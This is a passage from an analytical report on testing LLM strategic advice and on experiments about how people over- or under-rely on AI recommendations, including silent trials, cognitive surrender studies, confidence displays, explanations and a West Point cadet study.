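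Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, report that models mostly favoured differentiation over commoditisation, and long-term strategies over short-term ones, whatever the company's circumstances. The study covered seven models and 15,000 simulations, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. In many cases the models kept the same preference when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons. McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, attributes both the strengths and the weaknesses of LLMs to their sensitivity to how often material appears in their training data, which would help explain why they favour fashionable strategies.

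Fashionable advice of this kind could easily receive strong warrant. T2 and T3 give a higher level to a recommendation that stays the same when the situation changes, but a model that ignores the situation will also pass them. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model might receive strong warrant for every recommendation, and suggest testing models on varied decisions before using them.

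A firm can also add a control question that should change the answer. The bike maker could tell the model that the company has one month's cash left and no lender. If the model still recommends entering Poland, its consistency on the other versions is much less reassuring. The published certificate has no such test, but adding one takes only another query. The test shows whether the model's advice depends on the situation, but not whether the advice is correct.

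Planted evidence can also survive all these tests, since the same false report may be in the file behind every version of the question.

The certificate is therefore more useful for finding weak recommendations than for confirming strong ones. A reversal at T0 or T1 is a good reason to give a recommendation little weight, but a recommendation that passes all four tests may still be a stable error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reaches a similar conclusion about voting among models, and argues that gains in reliability must come from better individual models or from grounding their answers in outside sources.

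### Scoring forecasts

One source of outside evidence is the system's record of predicting events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal method, which is to ask about future events, record the predictions, and score them once the outcomes are known. Nobody can score "enter Poland first" this way, but the recommendation probably depends on predictions that can be scored, such as whether the rival will launch by September.

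The usual measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters who exaggerate their probabilities score worse on average than if they had reported them honestly.

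The main drawback of testing a system on forecasts is the time it takes. Staff also have to word each question so that nobody can dispute the outcome later, and they need a lot of questions. If a system gets 14 of 20 yes-or-no forecasts right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Twenty forecasts about the same market provide even less evidence, because one surprise could make many of them wrong at once.

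Good forecasts don't guarantee good recommendations. A board deciding whether to enter a market needs to know what will happen if the firm enters and what will happen if it waits. The board can observe only one of these outcomes, so it can never check the forecasts about the option it rejects.

### Trials on past cases

Trials on past cases are faster. Staff give the system the information that was available before an old decision and compare its advice with what happened. They might run dozens of cases in a few weeks, though reconstructing what people knew at the time takes careful work.

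When an LLM is tested on a past decision, its training data may include the outcome. An LLM asked whether a company should launch a touchscreen phone in 2007 was probably trained on thousands of articles about how that went. Removing the names may not help if the case is still recognisable. A model that searches the web can also find later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that date filters don't remove all of it.

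The choice of questions can give away the answer too. If researchers in 2026 test a model on old questions that already have answers, they can include "Will this rival enter Poland by 2030?" only if the rival has already entered, because nobody can confirm a "no" until 2030. A model could get every such question right by always answering "yes". Researchers can avoid this by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

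A firm can reduce the risk of leaks by choosing cases that ended after the model's training cutoff, or unpublished ones from its own files. Either choice leaves fewer cases. People also tend to keep better records of dramatic successes and failures than of ordinary decisions, so even a large archive may give a misleading sample.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system advises on live decisions, but the decision-makers don't see its advice. Staff record the advice and later compare it with what the decision-makers did and how things turned out. The advice can't draw on outcomes that haven't happened yet, and it has to be based on the same late and contradictory reports that the decision-makers receive. The comparison is also easier to interpret because the advice can't influence their choices.

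During the trial, the organisation pays for the extra work and, if the system is good, goes without useful advice. This loss from relying too little on the system may be large where delay harms people. The trial also can't show how people would respond to the advice once they saw it.

The biggest obstacle to testing a recommendation is the small number of cases. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) describes an experiment on methods for replacing a model's doubtful answers. Such a method can improve results only where the original answer was wrong. On one set of arithmetic problems, the model made four errors, but the statistical test needed at least six changed results to show a significant benefit, so even a perfect method could not have shown one.

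The same limit applies to advice for people. If a useless system is equally likely to correct an error or introduce one, five changes that are all improvements would give a two-sided p-value of about 6%, just missing the usual 5% standard. Six would give about 3%. Suppose a ministry makes 12 comparable decisions a year and gets three wrong. A system that corrected every error and introduced none would still need two years to meet that standard. A realistic system would need longer, and someone would have to know which decisions were wrong.

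A government that considers a blockade once in a generation will never have enough cases for a silent trial of that decision, but it can run silent trials on routine parts of the plan, such as predicting when ships will arrive. T2 can still identify facts that the blockade recommendation depends on, and staff may be able to check some of them without asking the model, as with the bike maker's battery rules.

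## How people respond to AI advice

A silent trial can show how good a system's advice is, but not what people will do once they see it. Experiments on how people respond seem to conflict. In some, people adopt an AI system's wrong answers without much checking, and in others they disregard advice that would have made them more accurate. Most participants were members of the public doing short tasks for little money, so applying the results to a general or a chief executive requires some care.

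### Friend or enemy aircraft

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), also had a military task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation attributed to a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could keep or change their answer. The instructions said the adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The experiment randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

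People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, including rounds where the advice matched their first answer and gave them no reason to switch. If half of the recommendations were wrong, as the design suggests, about half contradicted the participant's first answer, and people switched in up to 46% of those rounds.

People's willingness to switch to the AI's answer first rose and then fell as their knowledge of AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured this knowledge with an index that combined familiarity with AI, experience of it and the score on a short quiz. The predicted rate of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those somewhat higher up and 16% for those at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

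The fall at the highest level of AI knowledge is less certain than the rise, because few participants knew much about AI (only 25 of 9,016 got full marks on both quiz questions) and those who did may differ from others in ways the study didn't measure.

People switched to the AI's answer more often when the task was harder, by about 3.5 percentage points. The harder rounds always came second, though, so tiredness may have contributed. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two points, and had less effect on people who distrusted AI in general. A good test record may do little to persuade sceptics at headquarters. People who had done badly in practice also switched more often, with those who got no answers right switching over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

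Participants who switched to the AI's answer were not necessarily relying on it too much, because they couldn't know that its advice provided no information. The AI was right half the time on questions with two possible answers, so ideally nobody would have switched, but some participants had just read that it was well tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what makes people switch than about whether they switch at the right times. One result does concern the timing. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one was higher for those who knew more about AI, rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

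### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own reasoning. This resembles what philosophers call preemption, except that a person can do it without deciding that the system is an authority.

The experiment used seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others, each time with a short explanation.

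The first experiment involved 359 people in a university laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. The other 238 had one and consulted it on just over half of the problems. They got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway and the experiment didn't record what participants thought before they asked. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all problems, including those on which people never opened the chat. If it lowered accuracy only when people consulted the chatbot, the drop on those problems was about 27 points (14.3 / 0.53), which is large but much smaller than 80%.

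Access to the chatbot raised confidence more than accuracy. Since about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people with access got roughly 51% of the problems right on average, about five points more than people without it. Their confidence in their answers was 77%, nearly 12 points higher than that of people without access. Confidence wasn't significantly lower among people who happened to get more faulty advice. In a later experiment that measured confidence on each problem, it didn't differ significantly between accurate and faulty advice. So a minister's greater confidence after consulting a system isn't a reliable sign that the system was right.

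The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per problem. Without the chatbot, people under the time limit got 32.6% right, compared with 46.9% for people without a limit. Both groups followed wrong advice about equally often (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). But an analysis of all three experiments found that people in a hurry replaced a wrong answer with the right one in only 6.2% of the cases where they consulted a faulty chatbot, about 12 points below the usual rate. Accurate advice also helped more under time pressure. Regular users of the chatbot who had 30 seconds and accurate advice got 71.3% right, far more than people who worked alone with unlimited time.

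In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether each answer was right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. It also followed right advice slightly more often, so people had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

The same group still did much worse with faulty advice, getting 45.5% right compared with 64.2% without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave always combined the rewards with the feedback, so it's unclear whether the rewards, the feedback or both helped.

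### Relying too little

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) found nearly the opposite. In the study, 1,501 American adults judged whether factual statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true. Participants could search the web, earned a bonus for each right answer, and saw the correct answer after every statement.

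People got 73.5% of the statements right, almost exactly what they would have scored by always following the AI (73.3%). They would have done better to follow the AI when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, but their own judgment helped when it was unsure. On statements that the AI rated at 50%, where following it is no better than tossing a coin, people got 62% right.

People who give too little weight to an AI's assessment may be underrating the AI or overrating their own opinion. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues ran a second experiment that left out the individual AI assessment for some statements, so they could measure how good people's own information was. Overconfidence was the main cause. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true.

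In a simple model fitted to the data, people whose own information justified odds of 4 to 1 behaved as if it justified about 9 to 1 (4^1.6). They treated an AI assessment of 4 to 1 as about 3 to 1 (4^0.8), much closer to correct. Correcting this overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. These people therefore needed to know how often they themselves were wrong, and telling them how good the AI was would have helped very little.

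High confidence from the AI also led participants to make less effort. They spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one that it rated as 50% likely to be true, yet they still gave its assessment too little weight.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that software decide the cases where the AI is confident and that people decide the rest with the AI's assessment in front of them. They tested this and other arrangements on about 2,000 new participants.

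| Who decides | Share of statements right |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI where it is confident, and people elsewhere without its assessment | 74.7% |
| The AI where it is confident, and people elsewhere with its assessment | 74.9% |

The last two rows hardly differ. Nearly all the benefit came from giving each statement to either the person or the AI, whichever was better at it, and almost none came from having both consider the same uncertain statement.

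GPT-4o is an old model, so the team estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access. Sol alone would get 86.4% of the statements right. People who saw Sol's assessments and decided every statement themselves would get 83.0%, and the best division of statements between people and Sol would get 86.7%. Under that division, people would decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would add very little to Sol's accuracy. These figures assume that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o, which nobody has tested. Sol's true accuracy may be higher than estimated, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the team checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

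Dividing the cases this way lets the software decide some of them, which a decision adjunct has no right to do. It also requires probabilities that someone has checked against many known answers, and no such set of answers exists for blockades. An opponent could exploit the division, as the smugglers did with the cargo tool. A headquarters could still divide up the routine work that supports a decision, such as sorting incoming reports. But a person must make the decision itself, so the relevant comparison is between the first two rows of the table, which shows that the AI's assessment clearly helped.

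### Experiments closer to strategy

For *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict the share price of the chip-maker Nvidia one month ahead. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, participants first made a private forecast from a chart of recent prices. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

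In a summary of the experiment, Parra-Moyano (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's authoritative voice and detailed answers gave executives a strong sense of assurance, while peers supplied some useful scepticism. The advice itself may also have been poor. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that LLM forecasts of share returns are too optimistic and overestimate how much recent trends will continue. If ChatGPT told the executives that a rising share would keep rising, the damage came partly from the advice and only partly from how they treated it.

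The result is suggestive, but it rests on one company's share price. If Nvidia's price had jumped, the optimists would have looked wiser than the cautious group. The rise in confidence is a more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on what the price did, and it agrees with Shaw and Nave's.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an older experiment on work that more closely resembles strategic advice. It involved 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, those with access worked faster and produced better results. The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, because solving it required combining a spreadsheet with details in interview notes. On that case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer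 than those without it.

That experiment used GPT-4, and a current model might solve the same case easily. But people may still have trouble recognizing which tasks a model can't do. The consultants were skilled and doing familiar work, yet many didn't notice that GPT-4 couldn't do this task.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People with AI help usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks looked more promising. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

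Most of those experiments predate current LLMs, but the fact-checking results fit the pattern. People who saw GPT-4o's assessments did better than people who didn't, and slightly worse than GPT-4o alone. A ministry can't infer from this average whether its own analysts will improve on its own system, but it shouldn't assume they will merely because both are good.

### How both errors can be real

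Some of the apparent conflict comes from what researchers choose to measure. Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A user rejects 15 of the 90 right answers and follows seven of the ten wrong ones, so she gets 78 right. A researcher who looks only at the wrong advice will report that she followed 70% of it and is far too trusting. A researcher who compares her score with the 90 she would have got by always following the system will report that she relies on it too little. Both descriptions are accurate, but her larger problem is that she can hardly tell good advice from bad. The same was true in most of the data that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

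Shaw and Nave's results show people relying on AI both too much and too little. With an accurate chatbot available, people still got 29% of the problems wrong, mainly because they often didn't ask it. Frequent users and abstainers were largely different people. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. They trusted AI less than the others did, and their accuracy hardly depended on whether the chatbot was right. The roughly 80% rate of following wrong advice excludes everyone who didn't ask. In the fact-checking experiment, everybody saw the AI's assessment, whether or not they wanted it.

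The form of the advice also differed. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a finished answer with a reason, which a person can adopt without having an opinion of their own. In the fact-checking experiment, people got only a probability, such as 70%, and still had to decide what to make of it. They could search the web, and those who did tended to put too much faith in what they found. Many leaders will receive advice more like the chatbot's, because LLMs write fluent recommendations by default.

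The effect of AI advice on people's effort may also vary by setting. The fact-checkers made less effort when the AI was confident, but this barely reduced the quality of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort so much that people did better overall with less precise ones. An organisation that upgrades its AI may therefore get worse decisions if its staff stop examining the evidence themselves.

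Expertise seems to change which mistake people make. In earlier work, a team including Agarwal found that professional radiologists weighed their own information about correctly but treated an AI assessment of 4 to 1 as if it were only about 1.4 to 1 (4^0.26). The fact-checkers, by contrast, had overrated themselves. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to it. This is a hypothesis based on two different tasks. No experiment described here varied expertise, feedback, time and the form of the advice together, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

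### After a visible error

People often stop using an algorithm once they have seen it make a mistake. In the classic study, *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether their reward would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm forecast, and make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

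It is reasonable to trust an AI system less after it makes an error, but how much less depends on its record. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80% chance that a new system is good (right 90% of the time) and a 20% chance that it is mediocre (right 60% of the time). Because a mediocre system is four times as likely to make an error, a wrong first answer should lower the chance that the system is good from 80% to 50%. If the system instead answers 20 independent questions correctly before its first error, the chance that it is good is still above 99.9%. An analyst who uses a system daily should therefore lose very little trust after a mistake that should matter a great deal to a leader who has consulted it twice.

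Losing trust sharply after an early failure is less foolish in strategic work than in Dietvorst's experiments, where people had seen many forecasts. It becomes a mistake when the leader also stops using the system for tasks it has long done well, because an error in predicting an opponent is weak evidence of whether the system can calculate fuel needs.

More recent experiments suggest that seeing errors doesn't always put people off using AI advice. Shaw and Nave's third group kept learning that answers they had taken from the chatbot were wrong, yet those who continued to consult it followed its accurate answers 92% of the time. Participants in the fact-checking experiment also saw the AI's errors as they went along, but still gave its assessments nearly the right weight. One possible reason is that people already expect some errors when an AI gives a probability such as 70%. Another is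 that people have become used to chatbots making mistakes. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

Trust may even rise when errors stay hidden, for example when a leader reinforces a border needlessly and no attack follows. Visible errors are likely to be dramatic, so a leader's trust may depend more on how embarrassing the mistakes were than on how many there were.

### From volunteers to commanders

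Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are a fair stand-in for the people who would do their task, identifying aircraft, since those people are fairly junior and there is no obvious reason why they would respond to advice differently from anyone else. That is plausible for a judgement made in seven seconds, but much less so for a commander who has weeks to choose a plan and a staff to argue with. Horowitz and Kahn also recommend studying elites and people directly involved in national security.

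Seniority doesn't seem to protect people from bad advice. Using ChatGPT made the executives' forecasts worse, and experienced consultants did worse on a business case with GPT-4 than without it. The Charter survey described earlier also suggests this. The radiologists, by contrast, gave AI too little weight. This may be because they were working on the kind of case they see every day, while the executives were guessing at a share price, and running a company is little help with that. If so, an admiral might give too little weight to AI advice about ships and too much to AI advice about sanctions.

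High stakes might make leaders more careful with AI advice than volunteers in studies are. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. But wariness alone can lead people to reject good advice along with bad. Shaw and Nave's participants became more discerning when they were given both rewards and immediate feedback. A leader deciding on a blockade has an incentive to choose well but gets no immediate feedback.

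The percentages from these experiments shouldn't be applied to real strategic decisions. About half of the advice was wrong by design in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and apparently in Horowitz and Kahn's too. People would soon stop using a system that erred so often on routine work, while one that rarely errs gives them little practice in catching mistakes. None of the experiments had an opponent who planted evidence, a superior who wanted a particular answer, or a staff that had already used the same system to write the briefing. People became more confident after consulting an AI system, even when its advice was bad. This finding is the most likely to carry over, because it appeared among both volunteers solving puzzles and executives making forecasts.

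## Procedures, interfaces and training that improve reliance

Warning people to be careful probably won't do much if advice makes them more confident whether or not it is good. Organisations can also change what people see, when they see it and how they practise. Anyone testing these changes has to count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, because reducing the first error may increase the second. Most of the trials used short tasks with known answers and small groups, so they are better evidence of whether a change helps or harms than of how large its effect would be in a ministry.

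### Judgement before advice

The simplest procedure is to write down one's own answer, with a probability, before looking at the AI system's. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that fighting will reach a foreign capital where her country has an embassy. A warning from a system with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise her estimate to about 43%. But if she reads the warning first, her estimate may already include it, and adjusting for the warning again would raise the estimate from 43% to 69%. Writing down the 20% beforehand stops her from counting the warning twice. It also builds a record of how often she is right without help. The participants in the fact-checking experiment needed such a record, since their main error was overrating their own information.

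Evidence for this step is limited. Researchers often have participants answer before seeing the advice, but they do this to measure the advice's influence. Because every participant answers first, these experiments can't show what effect the step itself has.

Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's advice clearly isn't enough on its own. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer questions about meal planning for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people who had first answered correctly gave up their answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). The executives who predicted Nvidia's share price had also made a private forecast first, and those who then consulted ChatGPT still ended up with worse forecasts.

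The procedure takes a few minutes, and it may make people stubborn. People already discount advice that is far from their first opinion, and a minister may find it harder to abandon a figure that her staff have seen. Keeping the figure private until the end might help, but that is a guess.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display puts a number beside each recommendation to help users decide how far to rely on it. In the meal-planning experiment, participants saw each question a third time with one of six aids, and those who saw the AI's confidence became significantly more accurate. Two aids meant to make people think harder had no significant effect on accuracy. One asked participants for their own input, and the other showed them AI-generated questions about the suggestion. Chen and colleagues suggest that such questions overloaded people, while a percentage is quick to read.

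With only 18 people per aid, the experiment can't show that confidence displays work better than questions. The value of written explanations and performance charts is also unclear from this experiment. According to the paper's abstract, both raised accuracy, but neither effect is statistically significant in the results.

A confidence display can do harm if the numbers are wrong. Suppose an official needs to be 80% sure before acting, and a system shows 85% on a set of recommendations of which only 70% are right. She will act on all of them, when she shouldn't act on any without further evidence. An LLM's stated confidence is a weak sign that its answer is right, so somebody has to compare the displayed figures with outcomes and correct them, as the fact-checking researchers did for GPT-4o. For rare decisions nobody has those outcomes, so it would be more honest to display the number of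 comparable cases, even if it is zero.

### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to help people recognize bad advice by the bad reasons behind it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* with 200 people who judged whether cars cost more or less than $15,000. Everyone saw a computer model's answer for each of twelve cars, and about half also saw which features of the car had pushed that answer up or down.

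The explanations had opposing effects on how often people abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. They made the model seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent did this less often. But those people also thought the model more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with abandoning right answers more often. No comparable pattern appeared for cases where the model led people to correct a mistake.

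This doesn't establish that explanations do harm overall. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they measured the attitudes with a questionnaire after the task, so people who had often followed the model might have called it competent to justify doing so. The errors were also unusual, because the model was about 98% accurate and the team tampered with some of its input data to produce mistakes that people had a chance of noticing. Users of such a model would normally see fewer errors, and those would be harder to notice.

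Explanations seem to help least with hard decisions, when people need them most. In experiments reported in Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), people relied too much on AI when decisions were hard and after repeated use. Feature-based explanations, like those in the car experiment, didn't effectively prevent this. In one study, they reduced overreliance in easy decisions but not in hard ones. People need some idea of the right answer to recognise a bad explanation for a wrong one, and they may not have that in a strategic decision.

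Explanations can considerably change the behaviour of people who trust AI less than human sources. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, but explanations reduced this aversion. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, but more detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias.

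Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. Participants' willingness to approve a strike also does not show whether the strike is justified. If the AI system was less reliable than the officers, the participants were right to treat it differently, and the extra detail made them less cautious than they should have been.

### Prompts that change with the user's trust

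An aid that helps people who doubt an AI can mislead those who trust it readily, so the software could adjust what it shows to each user's level of trust. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with members of the public answering science questions and with doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI system's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the system.

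Doctors' trust in the system predicted how often they wrongly accepted or rejected its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive version showed reasons for the system's answer when users' trust was low, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was high. In the best case, this cut inappropriate reliance by 38% and improved accuracy by 20%. Forcing people to pause before answering reduced overreliance but not underreliance, which makes sense because a pause gives sceptics no new reason to accept the advice. The approach also worked with a real LLM in place of the simulated system.

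The groups were small, with 30 people per condition on the science questions and 20 on the diagnoses. The software also relied on users to report their trust after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour alone, their methods weren't accurate enough. A chief of staff could ask a commander to rate their trust, but commanders may not answer candidly if a low rating reflects badly on an expensive system.

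A bigger difficulty for strategic use is that these participants learned the right answer within moments, so their trust rose and fell with the system's performance. Without such quick feedback, a leader's trust may depend on fluent writing or on what colleagues think. It is also somewhat uncomfortable to have software choose its arguments according to the user's state of mind. An organisation that adopts it should let users see both sets of reasons on request.

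### An AI system that argues the other side

The reasons shown to trusting users are the closest thing in these trials to a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a proposal whatever they think of it. An organisation could go further and have a second LLM argue against every recommendation. *Who Does What*, a review of 113 papers by Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), suggests that this would at least change the output. They identify 17 roles that people give LLMs in decision-making, and their tests on clinical cases indicate that the choice of role can affect the answers. They also note that many new roles are proposed without being compared with other approaches.

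An LLM told to object will object to good plans too, so the fact that it objected is almost no evidence that a plan is bad. But a fact in the objection that staff can check, such as a tide table that rules out the landing date, can be evidence.

Constant objections do more harm as the advice improves because, as with overrides, there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake. This is a reason to save the devil's advocate for important decisions and for users who are inclined to accept the advice.

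Since a second LLM may share the first one's mistakes, its failure to find a flaw shouldn't reassure anyone very much.

### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical change is to leave out the recommendation. The system sets out the evidence for and against each option, and the user draws the conclusion. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a version of this in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". Users can then reason from the evidence to a decision, rather than work backwards from a recommendation to decide whether it makes sense. They also have no recommendation to adopt in place of their own reasoning.

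In a thesis, Zhang explored a related idea with airline pilots who have to divert a flight to another airport. The software would support the steps that lead up to the choice instead of announcing a destination. For example, it might point out worsening weather at one airport before the crew starts comparing airports. Zhang concludes that this approach is promising and that pilots need to be able to use the support in small pieces as their intentions change. Zhang also concludes that recommendations can still be useful if they arrive towards the end.

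The evidence is mostly qualitative, so it is a better guide to what experienced pilots find workable than to whether they would choose better airports. Pilots also have standard procedures and a good idea of what a safe landing requires, whereas a cabinet considering sanctions has no such procedures and no comparably good idea of what success requires.

Leaving out a good recommendation deprives users of useful information. The fact-checkers were right more often when they saw GPT-4o's probability than when they didn't. A list of evidence can amount to a recommendation, for example if it gives eight points for one option and two for another. Showing the evidence first and the recommendation later keeps the information in the recommendation, but takes longer and gives the user more to read.

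### The West Point cadets

Training aims to improve the user rather than the interface. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) provide the most relevant military evidence in *What is Human in Judgment*, although their study did not test training. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point the aircraft task from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

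The cadets followed wrong advice much less often than the public did. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft's features themselves, the model's predicted rate of switching to a wrong AI answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores. The adjustment for practice scores matters because the cadets had got 77% of the practice aircraft right and the public only 52%, hardly better than guessing.

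The cadets seemed to be selectively suspicious. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. They were also more likely than the public to find AI exciting, and less likely to believe it is more accurate than people.

It is harder to say whether they also rejected too much good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected right advice at about the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. But these percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which gives roughly 519 rounds, close to the 516 the paper counts. Rejections in 44.4% of 516 rounds come to 229. If the advice was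 right in half of the rounds, the cadets "rejected" it in 229 of about 258, probably mostly because they had already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change. The figures therefore can't show how often cadets turned down a correction.

It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to training, because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and the study had no untrained cadets for comparison. The academy selects its students, 44.6% of those invited completed the survey, and the public sample came from nine countries. The public also took part three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying aircraft doesn't require knowledge of AI, but three years of experience with chatbots' mistakes could have made anyone warier. The cadets took the test only once, so it is unknown how long any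 effect lasts.

The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore overstates the paper's findings. Horowitz told the publication that training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole. A proper trial would train a random half of a class and test everyone soon afterwards and again months later. It would count both how often people accept corrections and how often they resist errors.

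Training that only teaches people to be suspicious of AI advice could be dangerous. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output and shot the aircraft down.

### One consultation from question to decision

The minister with the embassy could combine several of these remedies. To use invented numbers, suppose she thinks wrongly keeping her staff in the capital would be three times as bad as wrongly evacuating them, so her action threshold is 25%.

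1. Her staff ask the system how likely fighting is to reach the capital within 30 days, without mentioning what she would like to hear. Experiments support this step, since Allen and Peterson found that requests revealing the wanted answer shifted models' estimates.
2. Before she sees any output, she writes down her estimate of 20%, her reasons and the 25% threshold. This rests mainly on argument, because the experiments include the step without testing it.
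3. The staff ask for the evidence on both sides, with sources, and look at it before asking for a forecast. The support for this order is qualitative and comes from pilots.
4. The system warns that fighting will reach the capital. In past cases it gave such a warning 60% of the time when fighting spread and 20% of the time when it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 3, so her estimate rises to 43%. One small trial supports displaying confidence. The use of past cases rests on the argument that this one resembles them.
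5. She is now inclined to trust the warning, so the staff ask for the best case against it and she waits until the afternoon. Trials support both the counterarguments and the pause, but on quick questions with known answers. The counterargument points out that three of the reports quote the same militia spokesman, and the staff confirm it. They now think the likelihood ratio is about 1.5, which brings her estimate down to 27%.
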